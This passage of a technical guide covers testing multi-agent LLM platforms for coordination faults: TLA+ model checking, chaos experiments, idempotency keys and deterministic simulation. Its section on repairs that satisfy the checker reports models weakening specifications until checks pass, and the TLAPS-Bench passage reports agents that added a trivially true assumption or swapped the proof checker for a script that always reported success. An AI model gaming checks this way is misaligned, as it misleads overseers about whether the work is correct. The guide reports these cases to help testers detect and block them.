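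4. It releases A's write and waits for the confirmation.
5. It releases B's write.
6. It lets both agents finish, including any retries, and reads the total from the record.

The correct total is €565. If the platform rejects B's write because the total has changed, B should read the new total, €540, and write €565, so the script has to allow retries. The same script tests for stale generation if the intake agent's correction comes between A's read and A's payment.

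As in the partition tests, scripted stand-ins can cover most of the orderings, and a smaller number of runs with real models can show how agents react to a rejected write. A real agent may skip the read or repeat it just before writing, and then the planned conflict never happens. The tester should count these runs separately, like runs where an injected fault never fires.

The test should also fail when the tester switches the protection off. Khan's cost experiment included this check, and in each session only the unprotected version produced the anomaly.

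The verdict should be based on the record, because both agents in the canary case truthfully reported that they had finished. Even a complete transcript can show events in the wrong order. Khan gave agents five database setup tools that had to run in a fixed order. LangGraph started the calls at the same time, so the fastest finished first, and in some runs the platform sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. The transcript still listed the results in the intended order in all 33 turns with several calls. Khan simulated the tools and their delays but used the real LangGraph and real model calls.

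Lyu and colleagues compared the end state of a concurrent run with the end states of the two serial orders. A tester can find the acceptable end states by running agent A before agent B, and then B before A. The comparison should cover only the fields that matter, since the wording will vary. The number of possible orders grows from two with two agents to 120 with five, so larger tests need invariants that hold in any order.

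Checking only the final product can also miss a conflict. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding run in which one agent overwrote another's work and the result still passed the official test. A pre-launch test should therefore also check the log for lost writes and confirm that every agent's task reached the record. Without the second check, a platform that silently drops the reviewer's change, as Khan's protected runtimes did in edit-review, would pass with no anomalies.

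## Checking a specification of agent coordination with TLA+

A model checker tries every possible ordering, including those that a scripted scheduler misses because the tester didn't think of them, but it works on a short mathematical description of the platform instead of the platform itself. TLA+, developed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is the usual language for describing distributed systems this way.

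### How a specification works

A TLA+ specification describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. It has four parts:

- Variables hold whatever matters about the system at one moment, such as the messages in a queue or the holder of a lock. A state is one choice of values for all the variables.
- The initial condition, usually called Init, gives the values at the start.
- The next-state relation, usually called Next, lists the possible steps. Each step has a condition for when it can happen and a rule for how it changes the variables. Nothing else can happen in the middle of a step.
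- The invariants are the rules to check, such as the shop's limit of one refund per order.

The standard model checker, TLC, applies every possible step to each initial state, then does the same with the resulting states until it finds no new ones. When several agents could act next, TLC tries each of them, so it covers every interleaving. If it reaches a state that breaks an invariant, or an unfinished state in which no step is possible, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of states that led there. In its usual mode, TLC explores short sequences before long ones, so the counterexample is as short as possible.

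Many people write specifications in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary program code, and have a translator turn it into TLA+.

The specification only has to list the outcomes that affect coordination, not describe all of a language model's behaviour, which is too complicated to write down as a formula. If a reviewing agent may approve a draft or request changes, the PlusCal code contains the branch "either approve or request changes". TLC explores both options in combination with everything the other agents might do. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraceFix* that it does so even if the real model would almost always choose the same one. The check therefore gives no probabilities. It also misses any outcome that the specification leaves out, such as a reviewer that replies with a question.

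### A coordinator that stops too early

Suppose the refund shop adds a coordinator that must approve each refund before a payment agent calls the refund tool. Agent A has order 1001 and agent B has order 1002, so the designer tells the coordinator to stop after answering two requests.

The specification needs three variables. One records whether each agent is ready, waiting, working or done. The others are the queue of requests and the count of requests answered. At the start both agents are ready, the queue is empty and the count is 0. Three kinds of step are possible:

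- Ask: a ready agent adds a request to the queue and becomes waiting.
- Answer: if the queue contains a request and the count is below 2, the coordinator removes the oldest request and adds 1 to the count. The agent that sent the request becomes working.
- Call the tool: a working agent becomes done if the call succeeds, or ready again if it fails.

In TLA+, the tool call looks like this, with w standing for either agent:

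```
CallTool(w) ==
  /\ state[w] = "working"
  /\ \/ state' = [state EXCEPT ![w] = "done"]
     \/ state' = [state EXCEPT ![w] = "ready"]
  /\ UNCHANGED <<queue, count>>
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `state'` is the value of `state` after the step. The two lines joined by `\/` are the either/or choice.

This specification is small enough to check by hand. It has 35 reachable states, and in five of them no further step is possible. One of the five is the intended ending, with both agents done. In the other four, at least one agent is waiting for an answer that will never come. The shortest route to such a deadlock takes seven steps, for example:

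| Step | Event | A | B | Queue | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | ready | ready | empty | 0 |
| 1 | A asks | waiting | ready | A | 0 |
| 2 | The coordinator answers A | working | ready | empty | 1 |
| 3 | A's tool call fails | ready | ready | empty | 1 |
| 4 | B asks | ready | waiting | B | 1 |
| 5 | The coordinator answers B | ready | working | empty | 2 |
| 6 | B's tool call succeeds | ready | done | empty | 2 |
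| 7 | A asks again | waiting | done | A | 2 |

If A asks twice before B asks, the coordinator gives both answers to A. B then waits forever, although its own tool never failed.

Raising the limit to three doesn't help. If no call fails, the coordinator waits for a third request that never comes, and two failures still leave an agent stranded. A better repair replaces the count with a "finished" message, which each agent sends through the same queue when its call succeeds. The coordinator stops only when it has received one from each agent. The repaired specification has 29 reachable states. In the only state with no further step, both agents have finished and the coordinator has read both messages.

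The repaired protocol can still run forever, because A's call might fail every time. TLC doesn't report this as a deadlock, since a step is always possible.

The specification also assumes that a failed call pays nothing, and the protocol passes under that assumption. If the tester added a third branch, in which the tool pays but the confirmation is lost, and a variable that counts refunds, TLC would find a double refund in six steps.

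### TraceFix: repairing protocols with counterexamples

TraceFix automates this process. Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 design protocols for 48 tasks, drawn from 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. The agents in these tasks share things like laboratory instruments, build servers or sections of a paper. For each task:

1. The model reads a description in plain language and writes down the topology, which lists the agents, the locks, and the channels with the kinds of message each may carry.
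2. It writes a PlusCal process for each agent.
3. TLC looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when everyone has finished.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample and edits the PlusCal code, and TLC checks it again.

TLC passed 30 of the 48 protocols (62.5%) at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with only four of the 16 hard ones. All nine tasks that involved only locks also passed at the first attempt, probably because the standard remedy, having every agent take locks in the same order, is well known. Retries, branches and handshakes between agents that exchange messages caused the first-attempt failures.

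Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. Six were the coordinator problem above, in which a central agent exits after a fixed number of messages and a worker whose tool call failed sends one more. In another seven, an agent committed to waiting for one kind of message before checking which kind had arrived.

One counterexample, 97 steps long, came from a task in which seven agents write a survey paper. A data analyst served each researcher once and stopped. The reviewer then returned one researcher's section, and the researcher asked the analyst for new figures. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. Few testers would think to script that sequence. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

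According to Xia and colleagues, TLC finished in under 60 seconds for every task, and in under one second for at least half of them. However, when they reran five hard tasks with a 300-second timeout, a manufacturing task timed out even at the standard limit of three messages per queue. The task probably passed originally because it used a smaller queue limit or a simpler model of retries.

### Running agents on a verified protocol

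TraceFix copies each agent's verified PlusCal code into its system prompt, and the agent then has to follow it. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents:

- Monitored: a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow, but agents otherwise act freely.
- Mediated: a mediator carries out every lock and message operation for the agents, so they can't break the coordination rules.
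- Prompt-only: agents have the same tools and prompts based on the protocol, but nothing checks their operations against the topology.
- Chat-only: agents talk in a shared chat room without locks or channels.

They ran all 48 tasks three times under each arrangement, with two models and zero, one or two injected faults, for 3,456 runs in total. The results below are for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini. Livelock means that agents keep acting without making progress.

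| Arrangement | Runs that completed all objectives | Average share of objectives completed | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% |
| Mediated | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but completed every objective in fewer than half of its runs. Xia and colleagues attribute this to its rigidity. When a tool fails in a way the protocol doesn't cover, a mediated agent can't improvise as a monitored one can, so the run stops with a few objectives unfinished. The freedom to improvise also lets monitored agents take steps in the wrong order, which caused their remaining deadlocks. Rigidity may not be the whole explanation for the mediator's results, because Xia and colleagues also report that the ranking of the arrangements was the same with and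 without injected faults.

The refund shop can usually fix an unfinished refund more easily than a second payment, so it could use a mediator for the payment step and a monitor for the rest.

Xia and colleagues tested what TLC contributed with a paired experiment. The comparison of arrangements couldn't show this, because the prompt-only agents also had prompts based on the protocol. For each of 15 tasks, they ran one protocol that TLC had passed and one that it had rejected, both with the monitor. Over 270 runs, deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% with the rejected protocols (42 of 135 runs) to 14.1% with the verified ones (19 of 135). Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The gap was smallest when they injected no faults, as one would expect if the flaws are mostly in how agents retry.

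This is good evidence that fixing a flawed protocol helps. It is weaker evidence about the average task, since TLC changed nothing in the 30 protocols that passed on the first check.

In one of the paired tasks, developers combined their features into a shared program. Under the rejected protocol, a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the agent running the tests could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. Without injected faults, both versions completed every objective. With two faults, the repaired version still completed them all, but the rejected one completed an average of 70.8%. But none of the nine runs with the rejected protocol counted as a deadlock or livelock, so it's unclear whether the circular wait caused the drop.

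Both models in these experiments are small. Switching to the weaker one, gpt-5-nano, lowered average completion by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or mediator and by 30 to 36 points without them. Stronger models may follow their prompts more closely, in which case monitoring would matter less.

Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 per task. Each monitored run then took 93 seconds and cost $0.19 on average, whereas a single agent doing the whole job took about 304 seconds and cost $0.10. A single agent therefore suits jobs where speed doesn't matter, since it costs less and can't deadlock with another agent.

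### Where the guarantee ends

TLC's result holds only for the sizes it checked. TraceFix fixes the number of agents and normally allows up to three messages in each queue. TLC reports a violation if a fourth could arrive, but a clean result for seven agents doesn't automatically extend to eight. *Token Coherence* used TLA+ to check three agents and one shared document, about 2,400 states, and explicitly does not claim that the result holds for ten agents. Larger checks quickly require much more computation. In one of TraceFix's lock-only tasks, the number of states grew from 336 with three agents to about 17,000 with five and 867,000 with seven.

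Xia and colleagues did not check liveness. They argue that a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, so a rule that every run must end would fail sound protocols. A verified protocol can therefore still livelock, as when payment agent A keeps retrying a tool that never works. The shop could limit A to five attempts, but A would then have to tell the coordinator when it gives up, or the coordinator would wait forever for a "finished" message.

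The check also doesn't cover the meaning of messages. TLC can confirm that a message labelled "approved" reaches the right agent, but not that the approved amount is correct.

The largest gap is between the specification and the running agents. TLC verifies the order of steps, but the agents are instructed to follow it only in their prompts. The monitor checks whether an agent may use a particular channel or lock, but not whether the agent is using it at the right time, and it doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. In the refund example, it wouldn't stop A from calling the refund tool without waiting for approval. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's place in the protocol. It could then reject steps that come too early, though agents might lose some of the flexibility that helped them finish.

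Engineers can also compare recorded runs with the specification, which they call trace validation. Brooker and Desai describe an Amazon tool that checks logs this way. On an agent platform, the log would have to include every message, lock request and tool call. A tester could then measure how often agents depart from the protocol, including departures that cause no problems.

The comparison can also start from the specification. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, modelled five agent protocols in TLA+, including the versions of MCP and A2A current in early 2026. They turned TLC's counterexamples into tests and ran 42 tests against official software for the protocols. The models violated Zheng and Zhang's own security principles in 33 of 55 combinations of protocol and principle. But some of these violations concern guarantees that are not in the protocol's documentation. Zheng and Zhang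 label these cases separately and use another label for errors in the TLA+ model itself. A tester should make the same distinctions before reporting a counterexample as a bug.

### Repairs that satisfy the checker

A model that has to make a specification pass may remove the part that causes the check to fail. In the refund example, deleting the branch in which the tool call fails would remove the deadlock. TLC would then pass the original coordinator, which stops after two answers, but the result would apply only to a tool that never fails.

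Similarly, five of the 29 repairs in TraceFix followed a timeout in TLC, not a violation. These repairs lowered the queue limit or simplified the retries in the specification, but the agents in the simulation could still retry as before. Xia and colleagues call the resulting loss of fidelity "semantic drift". In the paired experiment, the verified protocol did no better than the rejected one on one of the timeout tasks, and only moderately better on another.

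*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in agents that write TLA+ specifications of existing software. The agents had to make their model reproduce recorded runs of the real program, and some weakened the model until it did. In a model of the Kudu database's replication code, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The model then reproduced the recorded runs, but it also allowed a delayed message to delete entries already committed.

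Specula catches such changes by checking that the specification allows every recorded run, which stops it from being too restrictive, and satisfies separate invariants, which stops it from being too permissive. A platform has few recorded runs before launch, so a tester could instead list scenarios that the specification must allow, such as "A's tool fails twice and then works", and recheck them after every repair.

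### Programs that cannot deadlock

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes ZipperGen, a tool that avoids the need to search for deadlocks. A developer writes one program for the whole group of agents in the style of a message sequence chart, a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. The tool then derives a separate program for each agent.

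One agent decides each "if" and "while" in the joint program, and ZipperGen adds messages that pass the decision to every other agent involved in the branch or loop. In the refund example, A would control a loop that repeats until its refund succeeds. In each round, A asks, the coordinator answers, and A calls the tool. A's program also sends the coordinator a message each time to say whether there will be another round, so the coordinator can't stop too early.

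Each message in the joint program produces both a send and a matching receive, so no agent waits for a message that nobody will send. Bollig and colleagues prove that any partial run of the derived programs can continue to a proper end, and they checked the proof in Lean. The proof assumes only that each language model call returns output of a known type, so it holds whatever text the model writes. It also covers any number of agents and queues of any length, which TLC can't cover.

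The proof assumes that every loop ends, and it doesn't cover a model call that never returns. The joint program also fixes the order in which each agent receives its messages. A coordinator might have to finish A's whole loop before it answers B, whereas the coordinator in the TLA+ example answers whoever asks first. The language describes messages and local actions but has no locks, so two agents could still pay the same refund. ZipperGen therefore suits workflows whose steps are known in advance, and TLA+ suits agents that compete for shared resources or respond in any order.

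Bollig and colleagues also let language models write the joint program at run time, for a task that split an arithmetic problem among three calculators. ZipperGen accepted 28 programs from three older OpenAI models. All 28 ran to the end, but six returned the wrong number because they misapplied a rule about division by zero.

### Who writes the specification

Engineers at Amazon's cloud division have used TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. They have created more than 100 models, according to a 2023 talk, *TLA+ at AWS*. But Brooker and Desai reported in 2025 that many engineers struggled with TLA+'s mathematical style. Since 2019 the company has developed P, a language in which programmers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. Its engineers used both languages to model how one of its databases commits changes, and found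 a way to cut a commit from two network round trips to one and a half without losing safety.

Brooker and Desai expected language models to make specifications easier to write, but models do badly with only one attempt. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models with four prompt styles. At best, 26.6% of the outputs were valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed TLC. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ in 87% of cases, but only 16% of its specifications passed TLC, or 26% when the prompt supplied the names the checker expected.

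Even a specification that passes may verify little. Of the 30 passing specifications from the three strongest models in *TLA+-Bench*, nine never left their initial state and another nine checked only that variables had the right type. A tester can guard against this by adding a known bug to the specification, such as the coordinator that counts to two, and confirming that TLC finds it.

Language models do much better with tools and repeated feedback. Specula, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found 249 bugs in 48 databases, consensus libraries and similar systems. Its developers have reported 89 of them, and maintainers have confirmed 68 so far. On five of these systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same coding agent without Specula's tools and procedures found two. But Specula can compare its TLA+ models with source code, and an agent's prompt gives it much less to check them against.

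Models can also write proofs, which cover systems of any size. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2026) gave OpenAI models 70 properties of real systems to prove from their TLA+ specifications, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. Some agents tried to cheat. One added an assumption from which anything follows, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark blocks both tricks by keeping the specification and the property in files that the agent can't edit, and by grading each proof with a fresh copy of the checker. If the refund shop lets a model write the rest of its specification, it should likewise keep its rule about refunds in a file that the model can't edit, and check the result with a fresh copy of the checker.

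## Chaos experiments on tools and interrupted actions

A chaos experiment disturbs the running platform and measures whether it still works. It can show how the real software behaves when a tool breaks, which a verified specification doesn't.

Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down random servers in the live service during working hours, so that its engineers would design services that survive such losses. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned that practice and later ones, such as simulating the loss of an entire Amazon region, into a general method.

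### The parts of a chaos experiment

For the refund platform, an experiment on a stream of test requests could have these parts:

- Steady state: a measurable output that indicates normal operation, for example that 98% of valid requests lead to the right refund within ten minutes.
- Hypothesis: a prediction that this output will hold during a particular disruption, such as the refund tool rejecting every call for two minutes.
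- Limited disruption: the tool rejects calls for only half of the requests, chosen at random.
- Measurement: the tester compares the disturbed half with the other half, which serves as the control group.
- Stop rule: the experiment ends early if, say, an agent calls the tool more than 20 times for one order.

Fault injection is the part of a chaos experiment that causes the fault. Jepsen also injects faults, then checks every recorded result against a model of correct behaviour. Basiri and colleagues instead watch the output of the whole service, because written specifications of large distributed systems are never complete.

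*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a widely used statement of the method, strongly recommends experimenting on live traffic, which is hard to imitate. Before launch, there is no live traffic, so testers give up some realism. They may want to let a failed experiment continue to see whether the platform recovers, unless the experiment is running up a large bill for model calls.

### A steady state for agents

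Netflix measures how many streams its customers start each second, which is good evidence that the service is working. "Refunds completed per minute" is much weaker evidence, because it goes up when the platform pays customers twice and doesn't change when the amounts are wrong. Response times can also be misleading, since an agent may answer faster when it stops consulting a broken tool and guesses instead.

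The steady state of an agent platform therefore has to include the correctness of its results. The refund shop would track the payment provider's count of correct, missing and repeated refunds, and how often the agents' reports match it. It would also track how many requests agents pass to a person, though it may want that number to rise during a disruption. Tracking model calls per request would reveal agents that retry endlessly.

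Agents' output varies between runs, which makes small changes hard to detect. Suppose 2% of refunds go wrong in the control group and 4% in the disturbed group. A tester would need about 1,140 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the rule against double refunds doesn't require this comparison, because a single violation in either group is a failure.

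### Early experiments on agents

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes a framework that would simulate agent failures, communication delays and other disruptions. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project due to finish in December 2028. It reports the project's first result, a literature review, but no experiments on agents.

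Iannillo, in *ChaosLLM* (2025), did run experiments, on a single agent with five simple tasks such as splitting a restaurant bill. Three OpenAI models each attempted every task three times under each of five faults. The table adds up the outcomes across the models:

| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong answer without warning | Timeout | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responded slowly | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
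| Returned obvious nonsense | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Refused the call | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Returned a slightly wrong value | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Never responded | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

(The text of *ChaosLLM* gives 26 silent errors for slightly wrong values, but its own counts add up to 24.)

A monitor that tracked only response times would have flagged the slow tool, which did no harm, and missed the slightly wrong values, which led to a wrong answer more than half the time. In the 15 runs that produced a correct answer with an unresponsive tool, the agent never called the tool, so those runs aren't evidence of recovery. The models are old and the tasks very easy, so the percentages mean little for current platforms.

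*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) ran 1,280 trials with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the final state of the simulated records, so a polite reply didn't count as success if the booking was missing. Rewording the request and adding distractions or corrections lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

Gupta also tested faults one type at a time. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of trials when calls timed out, 97.5% when responses arrived incomplete and 93.75% when calls hit rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. But each figure comes from 80 trials, so the best and worst differ by only four failures.

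Gupta's comparison of two agent designs calls for similar caution. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that the extra complexity hurts recovery, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Amazon's advice

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises developers of agent systems to write down, before each fault test, which fallback should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable, and how long recovery may take. They should run these tests at least monthly, outside production, and block any release that fails them. The operations team should also hold a quarterly "game day", when it deliberately causes failures and practises its response.

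Setting the criteria in advance is good advice, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. But the system could meet all three criteria while the agents give wrong answers. The guidance also recommends Amazon's own fault injection service for faults such as throttling, failed machines and network partitions. These don't include a tool that promptly returns €400 instead of €40, so the shop would have to add that fault itself, along with a criterion for correct refunds.

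### Faults drawn from 1,774 repositories

Testers usually choose faults by intuition, but Iannillo and colleagues wanted to base the faults in their injector, MCP-Injector, on problems that developers report. They collected discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 of the discussions. About a quarter described a failure, and 70% of those failures were explicit error messages. The rest included wrong values, invalid formats, delays and calls that never returned.

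The injector draws faults in the same proportions. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the profile and, once drawn, affect every later call in the run.

The experiment combined 25 tasks, three agent frameworks, two open-weight models from OpenAI and three conditions: no injector, an idle injector and an active one. Each combination ran three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model scored each result from 0 to 10.

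Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23. The share of runs that finished fell much less, from 98% to about 93%. A steady-state metric based on finished tasks would therefore have missed most of the drop in quality.

The score can be misleading, though. In one run, the agent explained that it couldn't reach the map search tool and offered another approach, and the judge gave it zero. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.3. For refunds, the shop would much prefer an agent that says the tool is down to one that answers without it. Some of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 may therefore reflect sensible behaviour, especially since a permanent fault often makes the task impossible to complete.

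The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, was no more fault-tolerant than the one with 20 billion. It finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, and both kept about the same fraction of their normal scores. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in that fraction runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a sizeable advantage. The two models scored about equally well without faults, which suggests that these tasks made little use of the larger model's extra capability.

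The choice of framework may matter more. Runs with LangChain lost less than runs with the other two frameworks, but LangChain agents also made fewer tool calls than agents in one of those frameworks, so they encountered fewer faults. Iannillo and colleagues call this result suggestive.

They also point out that GitHub discussions over-represent lasting faults, because developers rarely report a problem that disappears by itself. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about brief outages, where a retry would help. It tested only two models, both from the same family, and no teams of agents. The profile also gives the relative frequency of different faults, not how often tools fail in practice.

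### When the payment succeeds and the reply disappears

In ReliabilityBench, calls that timed out never reached the tool, so retrying was always safe. When MCP-Injector injects an error or a hang, the call also never reaches the tool. Neither experiment covers the most awkward case for a refund, where the tool issues the refund but the confirmation gets lost.

Suppose payment agent A requests a €40 refund for order 1001 and receives a timeout. A can't tell whether the provider paid, and each simple reaction is wrong in at least one of the two cases:

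| A's reaction | If the provider paid | If the provider didn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a key | Two refunds | One refund, as intended |
| Assume success and write "refunded" | Correct | The customer gets nothing, and the record hides it |
| Reverse the refund | The customer loses an approved refund | The customer pays €40 for nothing |
| Do nothing | The record is wrong, and another agent may pay again | The customer gets nothing |

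In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) classify the first three as a duplicated effect, a missing effect and an orphaned compensation. They count a blind reversal as an error even if the provider did pay, because the agent acted without knowing whether it had.

Li found that the strongest models usually check before they retry. But the software underneath may retry first. When Li added automatic retries like those many client libraries perform by default, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retries hid the original timeout from the model, so it could not check first. A shop that sees double refunds should find out whether its client library retries automatically before blaming the agents.

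### Making a retry safe

Agent A can retry safely if it sends the idempotency key "refund-1001" with every attempt. The provider stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the provider returns the stored result instead of paying again.

Li tested what happens when every tool that needs a key accepts one. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried with the original key while the first request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The platform can prevent both mistakes by setting the key itself.

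It still has to choose well. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as

k = hash(agent, action type, content, time interval).

A hash function turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. In the refund shop, this formula would give agent B a different key from A's if B took over the order, and the provider would pay the refund again. The same could happen if the platform recomputed the key for a retry in the next time interval. Since the shop allows only one refund per order, the order number is a better basis for the key.

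The platform also has to know which tools accept keys. Trofimov and Novikov found that, in versions of the protocol up to November 2025, MCP servers can label a tool as safe to repeat, but the standard labels have no field for a key or for a way to query the outcome. Developers therefore have to learn from a tool's description whether it accepts a key. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 26% had no labels. Excluding one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools, raises the figure to 47%.

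### Ledgers and reconciliation

A key doesn't help if the program crashes and forgets that it ever sent a request. An action ledger, a lasting record of what the platform is about to do, solves this problem. After a crash, the platform goes through its unfinished entries and asks each outside service what happened, which is called reconciliation. For order 1001, the process looks like this:

1. The platform writes "refund-1001, €40, in progress" in the ledger.
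2. It sends the request to the provider with the key "refund-1001".
3. The provider pays, but the platform crashes before it receives the reply.
4. After restarting, the platform finds the unfinished entry and asks the provider about "refund-1001".
5. If the provider confirms the payment, the platform marks the entry as complete and updates the order. If the provider has no record of it, the platform sends the request again with the same key. If the provider can't answer, the entry stays open and a person looks into it.

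If the platform finds no record of a request, the request may not have arrived yet. Resending it is still safe if it has an idempotency key. Otherwise, the platform can wait before checking, but the length of the wait is a guess. In Li's tests, waiting two minutes was enough in 99% of runs when requests arrived 90 seconds late. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait was enough in only 84% of runs.

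A status query that lags behind events can do harm. In Li's tests, frontier models duplicated 31% of actions when they could check them only through a delayed view, and 13% when they couldn't check them at all. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a person.

### What each safeguard contributes

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured these safeguards separately by switching some of them off. The experiment injected ten kinds of fault into a program that carries out agents' actions, with 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing a case's status. A separate database recorded what actually happened.

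The full system, which had keys, a ledger and reconciliation, never repeated an action in 200 trials where the program crashed after acting or received the same request twice. Each of three simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of the 200 trials.

The simpler versions didn't fail every time, probably because some actions have built-in protection against being repeated. In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update but no status change, because the target accepted a change only if the case still had its old status. The refund tool could use a similar check and pay only if the order's status in its own records is "approved".

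Without reconciliation, the system still never repeated an action, but in all 100 crashes that came after an action was completed, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened. Removing the ledger caused no repeats either, but the system recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300. Xu concludes that preventing duplicates and recovering from a crash are separate abilities.

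That conclusion depends partly on the design of Xu's system, which reported the outcome of an unfinished action as unknown and didn't send the request again. Li proves that repeating a request with the same key until an answer arrives gives exactly one effect, provided the service returns the original result for repeats. A key, a ledger and persistent retries would be enough with such a service. Reconciliation is necessary when the service ignores repeats without returning the original result, or when the platform must check before sending a payment request again.

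The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. The rate fell from 319 to 42 on Linux, and from 21 to 3 on Windows, where the system wrote its data to an external USB drive. Most shops would hardly notice the slowdown, because even three actions per second allows more than 10,000 refunds an hour, and agents usually need seconds to decide on each one.

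A more serious drawback appeared when the system couldn't save evidence of an action. It did not mark the action as complete without that evidence, and 75 of 100 such actions stayed unresolved. A full disk could therefore leave many refunds marked as unresolved even though customers had received their money.

Each of Xu's trials ran on a single machine, so the results don't cover partitions between machines. The trials also reused 96 prerecorded model responses from only 24 cases. This made the comparison between versions fair, but meant that no live agent had to react to an unknown outcome.

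Li's experiments suggest that an agent's reaction to a safeguard matters. One safeguard Li tested included a message telling the agent that the safeguard would check before allowing a retry. With this safeguard, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of runs with a delayed request, down from 12%, and more often relied on a check that couldn't detect such a request. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

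The refund shop could therefore test in two stages, as with partitions. In the first, it can use scripted requests and crash the platform just before the request leaves, just before the provider pays, and just after the provider pays, each with reconciliation on and off. In the second, it can drop the provider's replies while live agents handle the requests, then compare the agents' final reports with the provider's list of payments.

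## Deterministic simulation and replay

Deterministic simulation runs the platform's real code thousands of times, choosing crashes, delays and the order of steps at random, and can repeat any run exactly. In a crash test, the tester chooses when the platform crashes. A model checker also tries many orderings, but it checks a description of the platform instead of running its code.

### One clock, one scheduler, one seed

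The best-known example comes from FoundationDB, a distributed database that Apple later bought. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* explains that its simulator runs a whole cluster of machines inside a single-threaded process, a program that does only one thing at a time. The simulator controls whatever normally varies between runs:

- The clock is a number that the simulator advances, so a long wait needn't take long in reality.
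- The scheduler decides which machine takes the next step.
- The network and disks are imitations that can delay data, lose connections or fill up.
- Every random choice comes from one generator, which starts from a known seed.

On the refund platform, a run might look like this:

1. The simulator starts with seed 4127 and 50 refund requests.
2. The generator draws a slow response for payment agent A and a partition that cuts A off from the lock service.
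3. After every step, the simulator checks the provider's payments against the rule of one refund per order.
4. When order 1001 receives a second refund, the simulator stops and reports the seed.

Anyone who runs the same code with seed 4127 gets the same double refund at the same step, and can add logging to see how it happened.

FoundationDB's developers run tens of thousands of simulations every night, and simulated time usually passes about ten times as fast as real time. In one of their most productive faults, "swizzle-clogging", the simulator picks some machines at random, stops their network connections one by one over a few seconds, and restores them in a random order. A tester could do the same to the payment agents, the lock service and the order record.

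*What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (eatonphil, 2024) quotes Will Wilson, who worked on the simulator, as saying that customers only ever reported one or two bugs in the database. Wilson now runs Antithesis, which sells this kind of testing, so he is not neutral. But there is other evidence that the method works. According to the podcast SE Radio, Antithesis found several serious bugs in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum before its major upgrade in 2022.

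### What the software has to allow

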